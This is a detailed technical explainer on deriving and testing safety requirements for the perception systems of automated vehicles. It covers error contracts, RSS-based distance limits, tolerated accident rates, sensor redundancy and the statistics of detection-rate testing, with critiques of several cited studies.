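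One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing 6 to 9 degrees towards it. If the estimated heading is right, the contract always allows LaneNet to place the car 10 centimetres too close to the centre. It allows a 30-centimetre error only when the car is more than about a metre from the centre, and never allows a 50-centimetre error.

In the vehicle model, a 30-centimetre error is also safe at 0.7 metres from the centre, but this contract rejects it. Perceptor fits a contract to the errors of one network, so another supplier's network could fail it by making different but equally harmless errors. The contract is a sufficient requirement, but it is stricter than the least demanding one, which a quotient would give.

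Checking estimates against a contract can reveal errors that would not show up in a test drive. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, and the car kept heading towards the next lane. The car would have stayed in the invariant set at low speed but left it at higher speed. The contract covers both speeds, so the estimate violates it even if the test car was driving slowly.

### Correcting estimates during a drive

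Using M directly requires the true state, which a car on the road doesn't know. The correction by Miao and colleagues for adaptive cruise control therefore works backwards from the estimate. For an estimate y, the preimage

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

contains every true state in which the contract allows that estimate. If a contract allows errors of up to 2 metres, an estimate of 30 metres has a preimage of 28 to 32 metres, and the controller acts on 28.

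Miao and colleagues learned the preimage directly from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, collected in three hours of simulated driving. They used a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Each query draws new weights and returns a slightly different true state, and these states together serve as the preimage.

The 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected car was unsafe are from a set of 54, which combined three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it used true values, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used real perception software.

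All three steering controllers used the same perception and correction, but one had nine of the 12 failures that remained after correction and another had none. Gaps in the learned preimage, where it leaves out the true state, therefore seem to matter more with some controllers than with others.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is safe if the preimage contains the true state at every step. On new data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, only 16% of sequences of 20 estimates would have none, so the proof would cover few complete drives. Most misses must have been harmless, because otherwise the correction would have failed far more often.

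The proof also assumes that any action safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking behind another car, but less plausible for steering. A sharp right turn might save a car at the left edge of its lane but endanger one slightly right of the centre.

### From tolerated impact speed to tolerated error

So far, the limits have been strict enough to prevent every collision. Engineers can instead choose the highest impact speed they will tolerate and work backwards to the error that would cause it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with a method that Buerkle and colleagues published in 2021. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", concerns hazards that arise even when nothing is broken.)

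The method uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe driving that includes a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

The following car's speed is v and the speed of the car ahead is w. The formula assumes that the car ahead brakes at a rate of up to c, and that the following car might accelerate at rate a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at rate b or harder. Yu and colleagues use ρ = 0.75 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b = c = 6 m/s². At 130 km/h behind a car doing 80 km/h, the following car needs 150.6 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 41.2 metres, so the safe distance is 109.4 metres.

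Now let the true gap be e metres shorter than the estimate. The car believes it is at the safe distance, the car ahead brakes, and the following car reaches it with e metres of braking still to go. If the car ahead has already stopped, the impact speed is √(2be), which gives

e = (impact speed)²/(2b).

The table gives the limits for this pair of speeds. Each limit assumes that the other error is zero:

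| Tolerated impact speed | Largest position error | Largest error in the speed of the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 km/h | 0.6 m | 0.6 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 2.6 m | 2.5 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 5.4 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 14.3 km/h |

Yu and colleagues tolerate an impact at 50 km/h and use simulation to obtain a position error limit of 17 metres, slightly more than the formula gives. Their speed error limit is about 10 km/h because it has to hold for every speed of the car ahead, and the same speed error corresponds to a larger distance when that car is faster.

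A vehicle can still crash when its perception module meets both limits, because each limit allows an error that could use up most or all of the margin alone. In the 130 and 80 km/h case, a vehicle whose module reached both limits would hit the car ahead at about 66 km/h.

A tolerated impact speed of 50 km/h is also high. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate that a speed difference above 30 km/h causes severe or fatal injuries. Lowering the limit to 30 km/h reduces the tolerated position error to 5.8 metres. For a pedestrian, the tolerated impact speed should be close to zero.

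Tolerating a high collision speed can also allow serious errors in ordinary traffic. When both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, the safe distance is 26.3 metres. A module could report that distance when the true gap is only 9.5 metres and still meet the 17-metre error limit. If the car ahead then braked hard, the cars would collide with a speed difference of 24 km/h, well below the tolerated 50 km/h.

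Oboril and colleagues use RSS to decide which distance errors matter at all. An error counts if

perceived distance > RSS distance > true distance,

because the car then thinks it is safe when it isn't. They treat a missed object as one at infinite distance, so the same test covers misses and position errors. In their highway study, Oboril and colleagues ignore position and speed errors as negligible compared with misses, but they give no figures to support this. It would be a poor assumption for Piazzoni and colleagues' jaywalker, where large position errors caused the failures.

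Sideways errors need much tighter limits than errors along the road. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) uses about 1 metre as a benchmark, since an error of that size can place a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. It adds that no universal threshold exists, because whether an error is dangerous depends on the situation.

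### Hard bounds and probabilities

If the overestimate never exceeds 1.5 metres, the braking car stops in time on every approach. Unlike the calculations with detection rates, the proof makes no assumption about how often errors occur or whether they persist from frame to frame.

A hard bound on estimation errors is stricter than necessary. If all other estimates are accurate, the braking car can tolerate one wrong estimate of any size, because the 3-metre margin gives it two chances to brake in time. Two wrong estimates in a row can cause a collision. A hard bound rejects the module in both cases.

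A learned module is unlikely to stay within a useful hard error bound in all conditions. Fog or an unusual vehicle can cause a larger error than any in the test data, and failing to detect an object at all exceeds every bound. Testing can only show that large errors are rare.

Conformal prediction turns such test data into a bound with a stated probability. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use it for perception errors. Sort N measured errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

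⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new error is no larger than this with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 measurements and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. For α = 0.001, engineers need at least 999 measurements, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest error they have seen.

The errors can have any distribution, but they must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable. One workaround is to collect many drives, compute a separate bound for each time step, and divide α among the steps. For a ten-second approach with 100 steps and α = 0.05, each bound may fail with probability 0.0005. This requires at least 1,999 drives, and the bounds are then close to the worst errors in the data.

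Geng and colleagues get tighter bounds by dividing the vehicle's possible states into regions, since errors often depend more on the situation than on the time. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. A search algorithm chooses the regions and divides α among them.

This helps the braking car, for example. Suppose its estimates are nearly always within 5% of the true gap. A single bound for all gaps up to 40 metres would have to be 2 metres, which exceeds the 1.5-metre limit. But the car's perception contract restricts estimates only below 20.25 metres, where a separate bound would be about 1 metre, which is within the limit.

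Software uses these bounds to calculate every state the vehicle could reach, then checks that none is unsafe. If the check succeeds, the vehicle stays safe with probability at least 1 − α. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that depend on time. Smaller sets make it easier to show that the vehicle avoids unsafe states.

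*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a probabilistic version of RSS that tests perception systems that report a range of possible states instead of a single one. Any action that RSS permits must be safe for every state in the range. If the range contains the true state with probability 0.99, the action is safe with probability at least 0.99.

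These probabilities apply only to drives like those in the data. Errors may be larger in winter, for example, than in data recorded in summer. A new controller can also invalidate the bounds, even if the perception module stays the same, because the controller may take the car through states where the module is less accurate.

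## From tolerated accident rates to tolerated error rates

A car that stops for 999 of every 1,000 waiting pedestrians still fails once every 100 hours if it meets ten of them an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often such a failure injures someone and how much injury people will tolerate. Engineers state the tolerated rate of harm for the whole vehicle, usually per hour of driving, as an acceptance criterion. They can work backwards from it to a limit on the detector's dangerous errors per hour, which is different from a detection rate.

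### Choosing the tolerated rate

Most proposals compare the car with human drivers. Oboril and colleagues quote a German government commission, which stated in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this criterion a positive risk balance.

The human accident rate depends on which accidents are counted. Drivers on German motorways covered 252.8 billion kilometres in 2019 and caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident every 130,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues want an automated car to be 10 to 100 times better than a human driver, so they aim for one collision every 1 to 10 million hours.

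Yu and colleagues take two lower accident rates from Mario Berk's doctoral thesis: 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for the United States, or one accident every 1.5 million hours, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for German motorways. The German rate is about 50 times lower than the one Oboril and colleagues calculated, presumably because it counts only fatal accidents. An acceptance criterion therefore has to state which injuries it covers.

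ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, also accepts other benchmarks. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists them. Developers can require the car to be at least as safe as a comparable existing system, reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or derive the tolerated risk from the natural death rate of an age group.

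The standard's worked example limits needless braking by an automatic emergency braking system to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 60,000 such collisions, the limit is one needless braking event every 10 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 would make it one every 20 million. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this comparison is strict because needless braking doesn't always cause a collision, but also lenient because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision.

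### What standards and vehicle rules ask for

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. A working detector that misses a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448, published in June 2022. It requires developers to identify hazardous behaviour and the conditions that trigger it, such as heavy rain. They must also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and choose validation targets, the values used to show that the car meets the criterion.

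Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) write in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that none of this has to be expressed in numbers. They also find the initial SOTIF risk evaluation coarser than the one in ISO 26262. It rates severity and controllability only as zero or not zero, and omits exposure, the chance of being in a situation where the hazard could cause harm.

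ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to identify and report when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs (Patel and Jung, 2026, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*). Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving systems. The draft suggests that a car whose driver must take over on request needs about as much real-world test driving as a current driver-assistance system.

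Vehicle regulations don't set a tolerated rate either. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors who are competent in ISO 21448. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also relies on a safety case, and its January draft set no single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers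 therefore have to choose and defend a tolerated rate themselves.

### The chain from error to harm

Yu and colleagues connect the tolerated rate to perception errors with a chain of four factors:

rate of harm = Σ (error rate × P(relevant scenario) × P(not controllable) × P(given severity)).

The sum covers every type of error. If the error is missing a car ahead, the relevant scenario might be that this car is close and moving more slowly. The third factor is the chance that nobody can prevent the collision in that scenario, and the fourth is the chance that the collision causes the kind of injury the criterion covers.

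To derive a limit, engineers fix the rate of harm, estimate the last three factors and solve for the error rate. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour, and misses and false alarms each get half of it. The probabilities below are invented:

| | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant scenario | 5% (slower car close ahead) | 2% (car close behind) |
| Not controllable | 10% | 20% |
| Severe injury | 10% | 1% |
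| All three | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Largest error rate | 1 every 10,000 hours | 1 every 800 hours |

One miss counts as much toward the tolerated rate as 12.5 false alarms. A developer whose detector rarely raises false alarms could therefore accept slightly more misses.

Adding the error types can overstate the rate of harm, because an accident that involves two errors may count twice. The resulting limits are safe but may be too strict. Yu and colleagues make a riskier simplification by allocating none of the tolerated rate to planning and actuators, which they argue simulation can verify thoroughly. But Zoox recalled its software for needless braking that probably came from prediction or planning, so this share should not be zero by default. If planning used half of the tolerated rate, both limits in the table would halve.

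Position and speed errors don't appear in the sum because Yu and colleagues give them fixed limits, based on a tolerated impact speed. They treat a class error as a source of position and speed errors, since the automated vehicle predicts a truck's movement differently from a car's.

### The charge against ISO 21448

An annex to ISO 21448 uses a similar chain as an example of how to derive a validation target. Putze and colleagues argue that the annex misuses conditional probabilities. The annex treats the probability of severe harm as depending only on loss of control, but that probability also depends on the scenario and on what the car did wrong.

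This matters when engineers put averages into the formula. Suppose an uncontrolled collision causes severe injury 40% of the time after a missed pedestrian, 1% after needless braking and 10% overall. Using 10% for both makes the limit on misses four times too lenient and the limit on needless braking ten times too strict. Engineers who measure severity separately for each kind of behaviour avoid the error, even if they keep the annex's notation.

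The annex also considers only one hazardous behaviour. In an example from Putze and colleagues, a car can hit ice plates falling from a truck because its sensors didn't detect the ice and it followed too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. If ten behaviours lead to the same harm and each is allowed the full tolerated rate, the car's total rate can reach ten times what is tolerated.

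Their third objection is that the annex takes its probabilities from field data, although these probabilities depend on the system. For example, a car programmed to favour motorways will follow trucks more often than one programmed to avoid motorways.

Putze and colleagues replace the annex's product with a sum over every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

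P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T).

Each factor now depends on everything before it. The bound holds only if the list of combinations is complete, and each probability needs its own evidence or a justification for approximating it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) proposes building such a list by tracing each hazard through a tree of causes and giving each path its own threshold.

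Yu and colleagues cite this criticism, and their chain adds up the error types. But they write the chain's last two factors in the same shortened form as the annex, and they estimate the probability of a relevant scenario from recordings of human drivers.

### Limits for one-second misses

To find out which scenarios are relevant, Yu and colleagues needed a model of how the car drives. They compared three models. RSS sets a minimum following distance, the fuzzy safety model brakes harder as the risk grows, and the "competent and careful driver" model brakes fully or not at all. The last two come from UN Regulation 157.

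The test data were aerial recordings of 53,761 vehicles on congested Chinese motorways, including 3,026 cases of one vehicle cutting in front of another. Yu and colleagues dropped the cases that never came within five seconds of a collision and those involving vehicles other than cars, which left 334. The careful-driver model collided in three of these, and RSS and the fuzzy model in none. Yu and colleagues chose RSS because the fuzzy model was poor at recognising danger when both cars had the same speed, and reacted too late when a car cut in from alongside.

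They then used HighD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. For each pair of cars with one following the other, they let RSS control the rear car, hid the front car from it for a set time and recorded whether the cars collided. Collisions were most common when the cars were 25 to 50 metres apart.

The last step was to divide the tolerated rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour among eight distance bands. Yu and colleagues looked for the division that needs the least test driving to verify. For small rates, the driving needed to verify a limit is proportional to 1 divided by that limit. The cheapest division therefore makes each limit proportional to 1/√q, where q is the chance that a miss in that band leads to a collision. If q is 100 times lower in one band than in another, its limit can be 10 times looser. For misses lasting one second, the results were:

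| Distance to the car ahead | Misses allowed per hour | Hours per miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 |
| 125–150 m | 4.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,200 |
| 150–175 m | 7.48 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 |

Yu and colleagues required the limits to rise with distance, so the first band has the strictest limit even though collisions were more common in the second.

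The calculation uses the accident rate itself as the tolerated collision rate, in effect setting the controllability and severity factors to 1. This makes the limits stricter, but the calculation also allots the entire tolerated rate to misses, leaving none for false alarms. False alarms appear in the formula, but Yu and colleagues never compute a limit for them because they argue that a car obeying RSS would respond to a phantom object with little risk of collision. That argument may understate the risk to a motorcyclist following close behind.

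The limits also combine an American accident rate with German traffic and a driving model chosen on Chinese roads. Some simulated cars collided even when they detected the car ahead, because the recorded human driver was already too close. A car that had used RSS from the start would have kept a larger gap. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers use their own planner and data.

### Mean time between failures

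Oboril and colleagues use a shorter calculation. They multiply the rate of dangerous perception errors by the chance that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The inverse of this product is the mean time between failures.

From HighD, they estimated how often a car is behind one that is braking, or behind a slower one that it could reach within five seconds:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Chance of a dangerous situation |
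|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting the last column by driving time gives an average of 19.9%. (The paper also gives this average as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range.) If the car is allowed 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour, it is allowed 10⁻⁵ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses an hour, or one every 20,000 hours. Yu and colleagues cite this result correctly. For one collision in a million hours, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses an hour.

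These figures cover only severe misses, which Oboril and colleagues define as those that change the planner's safety decision and can cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries. They left out false alarms after calculating that, at 130 km/h, a phantom object that makes the car brake at 8 m/s² for one second causes such a collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. This is a better argument than the one Yu and colleagues give, but it applies to cars on a motorway and is of little use for motorcyclists or city streets.

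### Why an hourly limit is not a detection rate

A car that processes ten frames per second processes 36,000 per hour. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour by 36,000 gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ misses per frame. A detector that misses 10% of objects appears to exceed this rate by almost eight orders of magnitude.

A detection rate is the share of objects in view that are detected, and a distant parked car missed for one frame counts as a full miss. The hourly limit instead applies to the number of misses per hour of driving, and includes only those that could cause a severe collision.

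In their own test, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of city recordings from Lyft, or 25,200 frames. The detector missed about 10% of objects, but they found only three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total, or 0.07% of the recording. Even that count is based on the worst case, in which each missed vehicle is stationary and the car is driving at the speed limit.

The detector had 12.1 severe misses an hour (the paper says "per second") if each missed frame is counted separately. With the motorway probabilities, that means a severe collision about every 25 minutes. Counting the three events instead gives 2.1 misses an hour and a collision every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how long an error lasts. Engineers need to decide whether to count frames or events before using an hourly limit, because if they count frames, a detector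 that runs at twice the frame rate would have twice as many misses an hour without being any worse.

Converting the hourly limit into a detection rate takes further assumptions. Suppose the car comes up behind 20 slower vehicles an hour and must detect each of them within ten frames. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour then allows one failure per 400,000 vehicles. A per-frame detection rate of 72% is enough if misses are independent from frame to frame, but the required rate rises to 99.998% if each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

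### Dividing the limit between camera and lidar

A team that builds only the camera detector will still find it hard to use an hourly limit on the whole perception system. Yu and colleagues divide the limit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the contributors could be added.

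Suppose perfect camera detections would lower a tracker's miss rate by 1 percentage point, perfect lidar detections by 3, and both together by 4.5. The camera contributes 1 point if it is perfected first and 1.5 if it is perfected second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. The lidar's is 3.25.

Yu and colleagues applied this to EagerMOT, a tracker that combines camera and lidar detections, using KITTI recordings. They replaced real detections with correct ones in steps of 1% and fitted a linear model to the tracker's performance. A change in lidar box accuracy affected the tracker's miss rate about 25 times as much as the same change in camera box accuracy.

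Yu and colleagues then searched for the least demanding set of improvements that would reduce the tracker's miss rate from 4.8% to 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, the limit for 25 to 50 metres. The solution allows a miss rate of 9.67% for the camera detector and 3.49% for the lidar detector, and requires box accuracies of 87.8% and 97.6%. It also allows false-alarm rates of 74% and 68%, because false alarms hardly affect the tracker's miss rate. All these figures are on the normalised scales used for fitting, so a supplier could not use them directly.

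The search treats an hourly limit as a share of missed detections, which is the confusion described above. The linear model is also too coarse for a target as small as 5.87 × 10⁻⁶. Yu and colleagues give the starting miss rate as 0.048, and rounding in the last digit could change it by 85 times the target. In their final check, the tracker missed objects in 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of frames, which they accept as meeting the limit. That rate is 24 times the target, even ignoring the difference in units. The Shapley values are useful for deciding which sensor to improve first, but they don't show that the tracker meets its safety requirement.

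### Letting sensors vote

Redundancy can make each sensor's limit much looser. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, first divide the car's failure rate among perception, planning and actuators. They then assume that the planner receives an object only if at least k of n sensors report it. With three sensors and two reports needed, the calculation runs as follows:

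1. The target for perception is 10⁻⁹ misses an hour, a hypothetical figure that matches the limit for catastrophic failures in civil aviation.
2. Perception makes a decision every half second, or 7,200 an hour, so the target is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per decision.
3. Perception misses an object if two of the three sensors miss it. If each does so independently with probability p, this happens with probability of about 3p².
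4. Setting 3p² to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ gives p = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.5 × 10⁻³ misses per sensor per hour.

Each sensor may therefore miss an object once every 650 hours, although perception as a whole may do so only once every billion hours. The limit for false alarms is the same, because a false alarm also occurs only if two sensors are wrong.

Changing the number of reports needed favours one kind of error over the other:

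| Reports needed | Misses allowed per sensor per hour | False alarms allowed per sensor per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.37 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 of 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 of 3 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.37 |

All these figures depend on the sensors failing independently. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, describe dependence with a correlation coefficient. For rare errors, it is roughly the chance that a second sensor is wrong when the first one is. With their formula and two reports needed, the allowance shrinks quickly:

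| Chance that a second sensor is wrong too | Errors allowed per sensor per hour |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.01% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Berk and colleagues argue that sensors with different physical principles, such as radar, camera and lidar, should depend on each other only weakly, and that redundancy would still help a great deal. At a chance of 1%, each sensor may be wrong 34 times as often as the whole system, but this is a tiny fraction of the factor of 1.5 million for independent sensors.

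### When rain affects every sensor

Rain can make sensors fail together even if none of them influences the others. Suppose each of three sensors misses 0.1% of objects on average, and perception fails only if all three miss the same object. Multiplying the averages gives 0.001³, or one object in a billion.

Now suppose it rains heavily 1% of the time. Each sensor misses 5% of objects in the rain and 0.05% otherwise, which still averages 0.1%. In the rain, all three miss an object with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Over all weather, perception misses about 1.25 objects in a million, more than 1,000 times the first answer. Nearly all of these misses happen in the rain.

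Berk and colleagues average a sensor's error rate over the weather, weighting each kind of weather by how often it occurs. This is correct for one sensor. To combine several sensors, engineers have to multiply their error rates within each kind of weather and then average the products. Averaging before multiplying is a mistake. The same applies to low sun and to objects that reflect little light.

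Rain can also break the independence that Oboril and colleagues assume between perception errors and dangerous situations. If it rains 10% of the time, and rain makes misses ten times as frequent and dangerous situations twice as frequent, the collision rate is 39% higher than the product of the two average rates.

Sometimes a sensor stops working altogether, for example a camera at night. Suppose that for 20% of the time only two of the three sensors work, and the planner still needs two reports, so the system fails if either sensor misses. The limit for each sensor falls from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ misses an hour. Accepting a single report at night would avoid this, but any false alarm would then reach the planner. Berk and colleagues suggest adding lighting or sensor cleaning, or not offering automated driving in such conditions.

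Real sensors are only partly redundant, because each provides some information that the others don't. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) therefore judge redundancy by the abilities a car retains after a fault, and warn that common causes of failure need a separate model.

A requirement can account for shared causes of missed objects by setting a separate limit for each condition. In the rain example, the car reaches one missed object in a billion if each sensor misses at most 0.44% of objects in heavy rain instead of 5%. Patel and Jung likewise apply a performance target to every condition in the operational design domain. If the sensors can't meet the limit in heavy rain, the developer can exclude heavy rain from that domain, provided the car can recognise the rain in time.

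## Testing a detector against its requirement

A derived detection rate is useful only if engineers can check that a detector achieves it. Tests can only estimate the true rate, so engineers choose a confidence level and work out how much evidence they need. As few as 69 independent samples can be enough to show that a detector meets the 95.7% rate the crosswalk car needed at its closest distance, but showing that a car fails at most once in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours of driving.

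### Tests without a single miss

A detector with a true detection rate r detects n independent pedestrians in a row with probability rⁿ. For 95% confidence, a detector that only just falls short of the requirement must have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

rⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln r.

For a rate of 95.7% this gives 69 samples, and for 99.9% it gives 2,995. By the same reasoning, testing a limit of λ failures an hour takes 3/λ hours without a failure. Testing a limit of one failure in 10⁷ hours therefore takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 34 years of continuous driving by 100 cars.

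A test that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true detection rate of 98% passes the 69-sample test only 25% of the time. Allowing ten misses in about 390 samples gives the same confidence, and this detector passes more than 80% of the time. Engineers have to fix the sample size and the number of allowed misses beforehand, because testing until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

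The samples must also be independent. At ten frames a second, 69 frames cover about seven seconds and could all show the same person, so it is safer to count different pedestrians. If the requirement sets separate minimums for ten combinations of distance and visibility, each combination needs its own sample. Testing each at 99.5% confidence is enough for 95% confidence in all ten together. At a required rate of 95.7%, that takes 121 pedestrians per combination, or 1,210 in total.

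### From measured rates to a satisfaction probability

Uncertainty in the confusion matrix makes the satisfaction probability uncertain too. Take the car that needs ten correct reports in a row, with a detector whose only error is to report nothing. If the detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, the measured rate of 99% gives a satisfaction probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. But the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is 98.3%, which gives 84%. With ten times as many pedestrians and the same measured rate, the lower bound on the satisfaction probability rises to 89%.

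*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) extends this to models with many uncertain probabilities. It replaces each probability with a range, calculated as an exact binomial confidence interval. A model checker then finds the values within those ranges that give the lowest satisfaction probability. If the ranges contain the true values, the real system's satisfaction probability is at least that high.

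The confidence level has to apply to all the ranges together. For a confusion matrix with nine entries, engineers can get 95% overall by using 99.4% for each. Peper and colleagues' published procedure corrects for the number of possible estimates in each state, but not for the number of states. In a model with hundreds of states, the overall confidence could therefore be well below the stated level.

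They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that steers towards a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the starting corner, the method guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs, while the vehicle actually succeeded in all 1,000 test runs. Tile size matters a lot, because the model must allow for the worst position within each tile. With tiles twice as wide, the guarantee fell to 3.6%. (The paper also gives a guarantee of 99.98% for the original tile size, so these percentages are only a rough guide.)

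### When the road differs from the test data

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test sample, but not for differences between test and road conditions, such as a change in the weather. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the bridge between a guarantee about a model and a guarantee about the real system. One such assumption is that data on the road follow the same distribution as the test data. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that papers often specified assumptions about sensing and perception too loosely.

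Peper and colleagues use new data to check whether their model still applies. Suppose summer tests put the detection rate between 95% and 98%, and engineers then test the detector on 200 pedestrians in winter. If they treat all rates as equally likely before the winter test, the probability that the winter rate lies in the summer range is 74% if the detector finds 193 of the 200, and 0.1% if it finds 180. With only 180 found, they can't rely on the guarantee based on the summer tests.

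In the waypoint experiment, this probability was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment. It was zero for ten environments with biased position estimates, where the vehicle succeeded in 3% to 51% of runs. But even the smallest of these shifts halved the success rate. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't say whether the model still covered them, so the experiment doesn't show that the check would detect a slight loss of accuracy in drizzle. The overall figure is also a median over all states, so it could be high even if the detector did badly in a minority of states, such as those just before the crosswalk.

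Engineers can make the model fit more environments by widening its ranges, but this lowers the satisfaction probability it guarantees.

### A separate rate for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate of the detection rate for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day, and updates it with field data. A car can collect this data in shadow mode, running the detector without acting on its output.

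Each estimate starts as if the detector had already had one success and one miss. After s successes and f misses, the expected rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and the uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 2/(s + f + 2). Herd and colleagues applied this to YOLOv12, a camera-based detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. For people, the results included:

| Situation | People detected | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
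|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog is not visible in the overall rate. A sample of 22 people is too small to tell whether the rate in fog is 10% or 45%, but it is more than enough to rule out 95.7%. A sample too small to show that one detector meets its requirement can still show that another fails.

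The data contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues assign that situation an expected detection rate of 33%, rather than zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67. A lower confidence bound is safer than the expected rate for checking a requirement, because the expected rate is 50% even for a situation with no data.

If the car is unsure which situation it is in, it can divide each result between the possibilities. When rain has a probability of 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Mistakes about the weather distort the estimates most in rare situations. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there were so few real fog results to outweigh them.

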